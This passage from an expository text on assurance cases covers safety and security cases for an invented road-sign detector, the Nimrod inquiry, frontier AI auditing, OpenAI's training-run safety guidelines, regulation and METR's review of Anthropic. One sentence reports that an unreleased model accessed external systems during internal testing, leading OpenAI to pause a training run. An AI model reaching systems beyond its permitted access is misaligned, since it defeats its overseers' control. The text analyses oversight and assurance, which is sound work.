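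The framework has another part, which examines whether the people, processes, organisation and tools deserve confidence. For instance, it asks whether anyone has authority over conflicts between the two teams. For the road-sign detector, the teams might agree on these exchanges:

| When | Security team provides | Safety team provides |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Ways to hide, alter or fake a stop sign | Errors that could cause a crash, and the 40-metre deadline |
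| Before training | Provenance of the images and a list of people who can change them | Road conditions the images must cover |
| Before release | Attack test results for the exact software package | Time available for extra security checks |
| After release | New vulnerabilities and the releases they affect | Safety tests that a patch would invalidate |

The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety*, published in March 2025, gives British engineers practical guidance on building such a case with SSAF. The club's Security Informed Safety Working Group is still developing guidance on how to evaluate risk where safety and security overlap.

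### Writing the security case with CASCADE

SSAF leaves the content of the security argument to the security team. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) presents CASCADE, a method for writing that argument in line with ISO/SAE 21434. CASCADE starts from assets, which are things of value that need protection, such as the detector's model file. The team could claim that nobody can replace the file unnoticed, list the attacks that would make this claim false, argue that a control stops each attack, and cite the test reports.

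CASCADE also builds quality assurance into the case. The team might add a claim that its list of attacks on the model file is complete enough, with a review record as evidence. Mohamad's earlier thesis, *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2021), explains that the method divides a case into layers and blocks so that different people can work on them in different phases of development.

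A method based on assets can miss attacks that endanger road users. A sticker on the stop sign damages nothing the carmaker owns, so the team would miss this attack if it listed only files, keys and computers. It should also list the correct detection of stop signs as an asset.

Security experts at a large carmaker examined a CASCADE case for the standard's headlamp example and judged the method suitable for the company's development process. Two researchers then independently matched the standard's requirements to the parts of CASCADE. They agreed on 71% of the matches before discussing the rest, so two competent people may build different cases from the same standard. In a study at a medical device maker, the researchers connected the security case to safety by adding information from the company's risk assessment matrix. They also proposed a new role to fit the method into development.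 These studies examine how well CASCADE suits a company's work, not whether it reveals more vulnerabilities than another method.

Evidence is a harder problem in practice. For *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations*, Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024) held seven focus groups with practitioners from six companies. They found that individual teams mostly handled security evidence themselves, without an organisation-wide framework, and that the main difficulties were organisational, not technical. A safety engineer using SSAF may therefore follow a link to an attack test report that only one team knows how to find. Before the teams agree on exchanges, the company has to decide who keeps the evidence and how others get access to it.

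### When safety, security and performance conflict

Links between the cases can reveal a conflict, but they don't resolve it. In *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*, Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues use car brakes to show how separate safety and security analyses can lead to requirements that interact badly. The British defence guidance *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) warns that unclear requirements for a secure connection can lead engineers to choose unsuitable encryption, which harms performance, or to create more work for users. Three such conflicts could arise with the detector, and the examples here use invented figures.

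Suppose someone publishes a way to take over the car's computer through the software library that decodes camera images. A patch is ready, but the road tests used the old library. Repeating the tests to support the limit of one miss in 5,000 approaches would take about 15,000 approaches without a miss, or 30,000 miles. The cars would be open to a known attack during that time, but patching them immediately would mean using software that hasn't been tested on the road.

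A quicker check is to run recorded approaches through both versions on the car's hardware. If the outputs and their timing are the same, the earlier road results are still good evidence for the patched version. If they differ, the owner can install the patch and require drivers to take over at junctions until the new tests finish. The security team must separately confirm that the patch stops the attack.

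The security team adds a filter that takes 0.2 seconds to remove suspicious patterns from each image. At 50 km/h the car travels 2.8 metres in that time. To report a sign before the car is within 40 metres, the detector must now recognise it in an image taken at least 42.8 metres away. The deadline has only two metres of margin, which is too little to cover the extra 2.8 metres.

Existing test logs can show how the delay would affect the failure rate. Any approach on which the detector first reported the sign between 42.8 and 40 metres would now count as a failure. If there were six of these in 15,000 approaches, the failure rate would be one in 2,500, twice the limit. Cutting the car's top speed to 45 km/h would shorten its stopping distance from 38 to 32 metres, which would more than make up for the delay, but the detector team has no authority over speed. The *Cyber Security Advisory*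 recommends passing such requirements to whoever can act on them. In the trial behind that advice, a team specifying a small plug-in for tracking drone deliveries wrote a requirement for the drone itself to detect false satellite-positioning signals.

**A robustness measure.** Adversarial training can make a detector harder to fool but worse on ordinary signs, as it did for the wheeled robot. Zhang and colleagues also report trade-offs between security measures and performance in a pedestrian detector. Suppose the training cuts the miss rate on signs with stickers from 90% to 30%, but raises it on ordinary signs from one in 10,000 to one in 4,000. Let *a* be the share of signs that attackers have altered. The original and hardened detectors miss equally many signs when:

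```
extra ordinary misses  = misses avoided on altered signs
1/4,000 − 1/10,000     ≈ a × (0.90 − 0.30)
a                      ≈ 0.00025, or one sign in 4,000
```

If attackers alter fewer signs than this, the training causes more misses than it prevents. Nobody can estimate *a* well, but the owner may be able to judge whether one sign in 4,000 is plausible. The average can still mislead, because an attacker may choose the junction where a miss is most likely to kill someone.

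In this example the hardened detector also misses more than the allowed one in 5,000 ordinary signs, so the owner can't adopt it without weakening the top claim. A map of known junctions might catch the altered signs without reducing accuracy on ordinary ones, provided the attacker can't also change the map.

| Conflict | Who decides | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patch | The accountable owner, with advice from both teams | The vulnerability and the cars exposed to it; tests completed and postponed; temporary restrictions; a deadline for the remaining tests |
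| Slow filter | Whoever controls the whole car's speed and timing; the accountable owner approves any change to the top claim | Worst delay measured on the car's computer; the new recognition distance; attacks the filter stops |
| Robustness measure | The accountable owner, because road users would face more accidental misses in exchange for fewer deliberate ones | Miss rates of both detectors on ordinary and altered signs; assumptions about attackers; alternatives considered; reasons for the choice |

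The safety and security cases should cite the same record of each decision. Otherwise the security case may keep relying on a filter that the safety team has switched off.

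## Who writes, checks and accepts the case

The accountable owner made the final decision on the urgent patch, the slow filter and the robustness measure. An owner who cannot delay a release, or who sees only a summary of the tests, is in no position to accept the risk described in an assurance case, even if they can sign it. Anyone judging a case therefore has to look at the organisation that produced it as well as the argument.

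### The roles

For the road-sign detector, the carmaker could divide the work like this:

| Role | Work on the detector's case | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Answers for the claim about missed stop signs, accepts the remaining risk and authorises the release | No power to delay the release |
| Engineering team | Builds the detector, analyses hazards and produces the test records | Reporting only the tests that went well |
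| Security team | Lists possible attacks and tests the defences | Joining after the engineers have settled the design |
| Case author | Writes the argument and links each claim to its artifacts | Working from documents without talking to the engineers |
| Independent assessor | Looks for defeaters and recommends acceptance, conditions or refusal | Depending on the author's manager for pay or promotion |
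| Regulator | Decides whether the law allows the car on public roads | Seeing only the company's own summary |

In a small company, one person may fill several of these roles. Developers typically prepare their own safety cases, as Buhl and colleagues note. An engineer who built the detector knows its weaknesses better than an outside consultant does. But the author can't also be the assessor, because someone who forgot about misted lenses while writing the case will probably forget them again while checking it.

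The owner remains responsible for the case after a regulator approves it. If the detector misses signs that the case said it would find, the carmaker is still accountable for that claim.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) shows how an AI developer may split the roles. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, which makes it the accountable owner, and a board committee oversees its decisions. The advisory group brings expertise from several departments, but leadership can overrule it, so its agreement is not the same as an independent assessor's. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

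### What the method assumes about the organisation

The method described so far works only if six things are true of the company that uses it.

1. One owner answers for the top claim. If one firm answers for the camera and another for the software, each may be able to show after a crash that its own part met its specification, and nobody has to explain why the car didn't stop.

2. The owner has authority over the whole design. The slow filter used up the detector's margin, and one remedy was to lower the car's top speed. An owner in charge of the detector alone could ask for that change but couldn't order it.

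3. The owner and the assessor can see all the evidence. Suppose a summary reports 15,000 approaches without a miss, just enough to support the limit of one in 5,000. The raw logs contain another 200 approaches that the engineers set aside as camera faults, and the car missed the sign on three of them. The camera is inside the system boundary, so these misses count. With three misses in 15,200 approaches, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 1,960, and the claim has lost its support.

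4. Everyone knows which configuration the case describes. This includes the confidence setting, the camera's own software and the car's computer, as well as the model file.

5. The teams share definitions. Suppose a different test of 15,000 approaches has two signs that the detector never reported and four that it reported too late. An engineer who counts only the unreported signs finds one miss in 7,500. The top claim also counts late reports, which gives one in 2,500.

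6. The assessor can refuse. If the carmaker has already announced a launch date and the assessor can only add comments, the comments are likely to end up in an appendix. The owner may keep the power to overrule a refusal, as long as the owner gives written reasons and the board or the regulator receives them.

An assessor can do little without both full access, including to the logs, and the power to veto. A single carmaker can satisfy all six conditions with some effort, but companies that share a system often can't.

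### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over southern Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct in a bay that had no system to detect or put out a fire. The danger came from design changes made decades earlier. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

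The roles existed on paper. The ministry's Nimrod project team had to accept the case, the manufacturer BAE Systems did most of the work on it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review criticised all three:

- They generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The work became an exercise in documenting safety, and few people were looking for dangers.
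- BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". It presented the task as complete without making the scale of the gaps clear to its customer.
- The project team gave the management of the case to a relatively junior person and didn't supervise that person adequately.
- QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed employee to an important meeting, failed to read BAE Systems' reports and supported the sign-off anyway.

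Missing evidence was only part of the problem, because a careful reader of the reports could have counted the open hazards. QinetiQ could have objected, but it had no grounds for refusing a case it hadn't read. A reader can do the equivalent check on the detector's case in a few minutes by counting the claims that still lack support, such as the two undeveloped goals in the first GSN diagram, and asking who agreed to leave them that way.

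Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which had shifted attention from safety to budgets. He recommended calling the documents "risk cases", so that authors would set out to find risks. He also recommended that they be short, easy to understand, in proportion to the danger, and written by people who knew the aircraft.

An inquiry into one crash can't show how many other safety cases are as poor. The finding that a better case would have prevented the loss is also a judgement about what would have happened in different circumstances. But the assumption behind the Nimrod case is easy to repeat. A carmaker might assume its detector is safe because earlier releases had a good record, although a model retrained last week has no record.

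### A framework for third-party assurance

An outside reviewer needs a way to find out whether the people in these roles did their work. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a process for this with four parts:

- A **responsibility matrix** lists the people with a stake in the system and what each must do at each stage of its life. They include leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the communities it affects.
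- An **interview protocol** gives the reviewer questions for each group, to check whether they did what the matrix asks of them.
- A **maturity matrix** is a scoring guide that compares both the development process and its results with good practice.
- A **report template**, modelled on business accounting, sets out the findings and recommends improvements.

For the detector, the interviews might show that no one had asked test drivers about false braking. A reviewer who read only the test records could easily miss that.

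Kim and colleagues use "audit" for a process that mostly examines a system's results after deployment and looks for violations. They use "assurance" for a process that also examines how people built the system, can start before deployment and aims at improvement. Other writers use "audit" for both. Neither term refers to an assurance case. The assurance process that Kim and colleagues describe ends in a maturity assessment and a set of recommendations, so an accountable owner would still have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

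The researchers tried the process on two real systems: a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early signs that the process is usable in different organisations and reveals problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that reviewers need flexibility and that the timing of a review matters.

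There is little evidence that the process is effective. Kim and colleagues define effectiveness as the extent to which someone can show that using a method causes the desired effects, such as diagnosing problems. But the research team ran both trials itself, without a comparison group, and the experts gave opinions rather than results. The study shows that the process can find problems, but not that it finds more than a competent ad hoc review would. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies.

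Their definition of "third-party" covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so it could include another department of the same company. A reviewer from that department might still report to an executive who wants the product released.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The levels describe the confidence an audit provides, not the safety of the system, so a very thorough audit can still reach an unfavourable conclusion.

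AAL-1 matches current best practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. At AAL-3 auditors would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. The paper describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

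The same differences would show up in an audit of the detector. An auditor who tests a model file supplied by the carmaker has to trust that the cars use the same file. Picking cars from the production line and reading out the fingerprints removes the need for that trust. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to make sure that the cars don't report one fingerprint while running another model. Because AAL-4 cannot currently be achieved, every audit of a frontier developer today relies to some extent on the developer's honesty, and the audit report should specify where it does so.

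Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to work under standard terms so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor, and to observe a waiting period before moving between audit and industry jobs. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and so have an interest in the growth of auditing. The safeguards are still worth having, because they would restrict those organisations too.

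### Judging the whole from a part

Brundage and colleagues use the term **abstraction error** for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a partial or simplified view as if it were enough to judge the whole. They argue that risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. Here are four examples of the error:

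| What the auditor examined | Conclusion the audit doesn't support | What the auditor left out |
|---|---|---|
| A model's answers to test questions | The product is safe | The tools, permissions and other software around the model |
| Products on public sale | The company's AI poses little risk | More capable models that only staff use |
| The software that guards a model's weights | Nobody can steal the weights | The computers that store them and the people with physical access |
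| A written rule that safety staff can halt a release | Safety staff will halt a dangerous release | Whether anyone has used the power, and what happened next |

The detector team would make the same error if it concluded from tests of the neural network alone that the car will stop.

An auditor with two weeks may do more good by examining one monitoring system thoroughly than by skimming a whole company. A narrow audit becomes a problem when the auditor, the company or a reader of the report draws conclusions about parts that nobody examined. Stating the scope next to each conclusion makes this harder to do by accident.

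### What OpenAI asks of its own training runs

According to Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety cases have become prominent in the safety policies of leading AI developers. The guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026 are unusual in applying them to training. The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (*OpenAI Publishes Safety Guidelines for AI Training*; Bu, 2026) describes who does what:

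1. The training team makes a case that covers how it trains the model to behave well, how it isolates the model from other systems and how it monitors the run.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the case and gives a separate view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
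4. The senior leader in charge of the run answers directly for the case and for the response to any incident, and the company takes this into account in performance reviews.

Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check it. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

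These rules would provide a critic whose job is to find faults and reviewers with real power to refuse, both of which the Nimrod case lacked. Their main weakness is that insiders hold every veto, and some of them are also responsible for research progress. The writer of the dissent report counts as an independent assessor only if they don't answer to the training team's managers.

OpenAI was still introducing these practices when it published them, so there is no public record yet of a reviewer using the veto. According to eWeek, OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run a month earlier, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing. The new process is meant to stop a dangerous run before an incident happens.

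### What governments require

A **duty to document** requires a company to record or publish certain information, such as its test results. A **duty to argue** requires it to show why that information supports the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. A duty to argue nearly amounts to requiring an assurance case, and it is strongest when the company must convince someone who can reject the argument. Current laws on frontier AI mostly impose a duty to document.

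California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They have to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify what they claim. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policy. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Developers don't need a Californian official to accept their safety argument before they release a model, but the state can penalise false statements.

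The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable models) must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

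The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, comes close to prescribing an assurance case, though the Act itself does not. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report must justify the conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable and describe conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which an assessor would recognise as possible defeaters.

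Some company documents describe procedures without making an argument about any one model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's processes for systemic risk and how it meets its regulatory obligations. Such a description can be accurate even if a particular model is unsafe, just as a description of AMLAS wouldn't show that the detector works.

Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI, according to *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. It has no guaranteed access to models before release, and nobody is required to act when its safety assessment differs from the company's.

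The committee lists ten gaps, several of which correspond to the organisational assumptions above. Britain has not defined acceptable risk, so the parties have no shared criterion. It has no legal power to obtain access to models, so an assessor may not see the evidence. It also has no power to restrict or halt deployment, even when a public body finds a case unconvincing. The committee recommends filling these gaps and proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, but its recommendations don't bind the government.

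| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Duty to document | Duty to argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law in California | Yes | No general duty to show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| EU AI Act | Law, with enforcement since August 2026 | Yes | Partial: providers must assess and reduce systemic risk, but the Act prescribes no form of argument |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, for signatories | Yes, for signatories of the safety chapter |
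| OpenAI's training guidelines | Company practice, still being introduced | Yes | Yes, to senior leaders who can each refuse |
| UK committee report | Proposal | Would require incident reports and safety evidence before release | Would depend on the wording of any new law |

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside reviewer may see evidence that the public can't. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

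METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Benchmark scores alone gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

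Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may be true, and publishing it could then increase the risk, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

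The terms of the review made that reliance more reasonable. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for the work free of charge. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that member's work.

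At least one outsider had examined the redacted evidence, but METR could not finish checking how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, because Anthropic dropped that planned check midway through the review. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power in their list of what an auditor should be able to see. METR also acknowledged a conflict of interest, since criticising redactions could lose it access to companies in future.

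A discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report from August shows why private access is useful. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public sentence was compatible with that figure, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the factor was well below two, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference.

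METR examined the argument in that report separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR (2026) had been harsher about the company's February report, finding in a May review that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought readers could learn little from it about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. An assessor can reach such findings only by following the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, not by checking that the report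 contains a survey.

METR could publish its disagreement but could not stop a release. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full, unredacted audit reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, even if the public gets a shorter version. A regulator or insurer that receives only the redacted version can still ask the reviewer what evidence it requested but didn't get, who decided on each redaction, and which conclusions would change without the redacted material.

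## Reviewing the argument for weaknesses

METR found the flaw in Anthropic's February report by following the reasoning from the survey to the conclusion. Long assurance cases make this difficult. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers then have to search for the argument, and some comment on the presentation instead.

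### A review procedure

The reviewer should first write the argument out on a page, with the top claim, the sub-claims and the evidence for each. If that proves impossible, the case goes back to its author. Otherwise there are five things to check:

1. The claim is testable. The reviewer should be able to describe a result that would show it to be false.
2. The sub-claims cover the claim. The reviewer supposes that every sub-claim is true and looks for a way in which the top claim could still be false.
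3. Each inference is justified. The author should give a reason why the evidence or sub-claims support the claim above them.
4. The evidence matches the version and context in the claim.
5. Someone has looked for defeaters and answered them. An empty list usually means that nobody looked.

Yu and colleagues describe a similar sequence in the GSN standard. Reviewers make sure they understand the argument, check its structure, check that it is complete and unambiguous, and then try to defeat it. Each stage takes more effort and more knowledge of the system than the one before.

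Here is a short, invented argument about the road-sign detector:

```
G1  The detector is safe on town roads in normal weather
 |-- S1  Argue over the ways in which the detector can fail
      |-- G2  It reliably detects stop signs
      |    |-- Sn1  Test report: release 4.2 found stop signs in 97% of frames
      |-- G3  It rarely reports stop signs that do not exist
      |    |-- Sn2  Test report: release 4.2 did so in 0.6% of frames
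      |-- G4  It works in rain
           |-- Sn3  Fleet report: two years of driving with release 3.8,
                    no complaints about rain
```

The argument fails all five checks, even though every goal has support and both test results are better than the original requirements of 95% and 1%.

No result could show that G1 is false, because it sets no limit for "safe" and doesn't define "normal weather". The author should use the limit of one failed approach in 5,000 and cite the list of conditions.

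The argument has a coverage gap because it has no sub-claim about position or timing. Even if G2, G3 and G4 are all true, the detector could still place a sign on the wrong road, or report it when the car is too close to stop.

We infer that, as with the original 95% requirement, a per-frame score can hide signs that the detector misses completely. If the missing 3% in Sn1 were three whole signs in every hundred, the failure rate would be 150 times the limit, so the reviewer should ask for the results for each approach to a sign.

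The cars will run release 4.2, but the evidence about rain comes from release 3.8. That evidence is also weak because it is only a lack of complaints, and a driver who brakes in time may never report that the system missed a sign.

If an assurance case lists no defeaters (reasons its argument could be wrong), the reviewer can look for some by asking the engineers what worries them, reading the fault reports and examining the frames in which the detector failed. Suppose many of those frames show signs with a low sun behind them. The author then has to fix the problem, exclude low sun from the claim, or show that the car copes with it. The accountable owner decides whether to accept any remaining doubt.

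A repaired version could look like this:

```
G1  On town roads up to 50 km/h, in the listed conditions, the installed
    detector reports each stop sign on the planned path before the car is
    within 40 m of it, and within 1.2 m of its true position. It fails on
    no more than 1 approach in 5,000
 |-- S1  Statistical argument from a road test
      |-- G2  The installed software handled 15,000 approaches without failure
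      |    |-- Sn1  Road test logs with the fingerprint of each car's software
      |-- G3  The approaches represent the intended roads, weather and light
      |    |-- Sn2  Comparison of the test routes with fleet driving data
      |-- G4  The approaches were independent enough for the statistics
      |    |-- Sn3  Analysis of repeated signs, routes and days
      |-- G5  The testers would have noticed any failure
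           |-- Sn4  Second team's check of a sample of the recordings
```

False stop signs need a separate claim. If the author doesn't have the evidence yet, the reviewer can recommend refusing approval or limiting it to a use in which a driver watches for signs.

### What a defeater attacks

A defeater can attack a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses "rebuttal" for an attack on the claim and "undercutting" for an attack on the link between the claim and its support.

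| Target | Example | If the defeater is right | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Last month cars with this release drove past five stop signs in 1,000 approaches | The detector probably misses the limit | Repair the detector or restrict its use |
| Inference | The testers drove past the same 50 signs every day | The test was sound, but says little about other signs | Test on new routes |
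| Evidence | The logging software discarded approaches when its memory was full | Nobody knows whether the test was free of failures | Recover the data or repeat the test |

A sound rebuttal is a reason to think the detector is dangerous, so the owner may have to take cars off the road. The other kinds of defeater only remove a reason to think it is safe, so another test may be enough.

Defeaters can also be wrong. For example, the five signs might turn out to stand on a parallel road, off the planned path. The reviewer should still record the challenge and the answer so that the next reviewer doesn't have to investigate the same question again.

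### Defeater Cards

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a standard form for such records. It derives 16 criteria from 46 papers on assurance cases and related documentation. For example, a record should give the reasons for dismissing a defeater and the risk that remains after a response. Each card starts with an identifier, type, version, date and status, followed by six headings. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented defeater of G3 in the repaired argument.

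| Heading | What the writer records | Low-sun defeater |
|---|---|---|
| What | The element under challenge, a description and the source | G3: only 40 of 15,000 approaches faced a low sun; fleet data suggests about 450 should have |
| Why | Reasons, assumptions and severity | Glare hides the sign's colour; a miss could cause a crash |
| Who | The people or tools involved and their expertise | Independent assessor; camera engineer |
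| When | Trigger, frequency and phase of the system's life | Sunrise and sunset, throughout use |
| Where | Component and operating context | Camera and detector, on roads that run east and west |
| How | Response, evidence that it works, its limits and the remaining risk | More tests; until they finish, drivers take over in low sun. They may do so too late |

The form makes vague challenges harder to write. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work".

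They demonstrated the cards on two systems, a small drone and a molecular circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more cards from seven systems. The drone card challenges the claim that the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft and other hazards in the air. Writing down the reasons exposed an assumption in the original argument that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. Badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's errors.

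The response on the same card is much narrower than the problem. The description mentions partly hidden objects and radar clutter, but the proposed fix keeps the camera from pointing near the sun, which does nothing about radar clutter. The card does list faults in several sensors as a remaining risk. A reviewer who checked only that every field was filled in would miss the mismatch.

Gohar and colleagues report that reviewers could understand the cards people wrote, but they give no measurements. They have not run a user study or compared teams with and without cards. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records and answers many minor defeaters but leaves out the serious ones. The number of closed cards is therefore a poor measure of safety. A better check is for the reviewer to think of the most damaging defeater they can and see whether it has a card.

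### Putting a number on confidence

After the review, the owner may want a figure for confidence in the top claim. Suppose the claim that the car obeys stop signs has five sub-claims, about the camera, the detector, the database, the decision software and the brakes, and experts are 95% confident in each. The top claim is false if any sub-claim is false.

```
Sub-claims independent:          0.95^5          ≈ 0.77
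Doubts never overlap (lowest):   1 − (5 × 0.05)  = 0.75
Doubts always overlap (highest):                   0.95
```

If each of the five sub-claims has a 5% chance of being false and nobody knows how they depend on one another, the confidence that all five are true could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 75% if no two sub-claims can be false at once, because the five doubts then add up to 25%. It is 95% if the sub-claims can only be false together because of a single shared mistake, such as all the teams working from the same wrong top speed.

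Assuming independence is cautious here, because 77% is close to the bottom of the range. But the range widens quickly as a case grows. With 20 sub-claims at 95% confidence each, assuming independence gives 36%, while the possible values run from 0% to 95%. To guarantee at least 95% confidence that all five sub-claims hold, without assuming anything about dependence, the experts would need 99% confidence in each.

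These figures also leave out any doubt about the inference from the sub-claims to the top claim. All five sub-claims could be true and the car could still slide through a junction because its tyres are worn. If the experts are 90% sure that the top claim holds when all five sub-claims do, the range falls to 68–86%.

The result also does not show where the doubt lies. Four certain sub-claims and one at 77% give about the same answer as five independent ones at 95%, but in the first case the owner knows which sub-claim to investigate. The inputs are usually judgements, and an expert's 95% confidence in a claim is different from the 95% in a statistical bound, which describes the test.

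Researchers have disagreed about such calculations for decades. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists poor handling of confidence and uncertainty among four main criticisms of assurance cases. Supporters of numerical methods have tried to fix this, often with Bayesian networks. Experts have to state their doubts to do the calculation, and the result can show which doubt matters most.

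In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) know of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers use it. The inventors of a technique typically present one example with a plausible answer, but no controlled experiment or comparison with past projects.

The objection is strongest when the number decides whether the owner accepts the case. If the owner demands 90%, the experts can raise each of the five guesses from 95% to 98%, and the result, assuming independence, rises from 77% to 90% without any new evidence. It is safer to use the calculation to find the doubts that most affect the answer, then argue about those in words.

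### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether large language models could do some of this work. They collected five published GSN cases written by people, each with 24 to 76 elements, including cases for a pain-relief pump, a messaging server and part of a self-driving system. They converted the diagrams to structured text, had the models review four of the cases and kept the fifth as a worked example.

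Four models reviewed each of the four cases against the four criteria in the GSN standard, using three kinds of prompt. One kind described only the task, another added step-by-step instructions, and the third also included the worked example. Running each combination of model, case, criterion and prompt five times produced 960 reviews.

Two of the researchers agreed on how to score a review, and one of them then scored all 960 from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The last three columns are averages over the four criteria for the fullest prompt, calculated from the published scores.

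| Model | Overall, task only | Overall, fullest prompt | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 1.33 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 | 1.51 | 2.83 | 3.13 |
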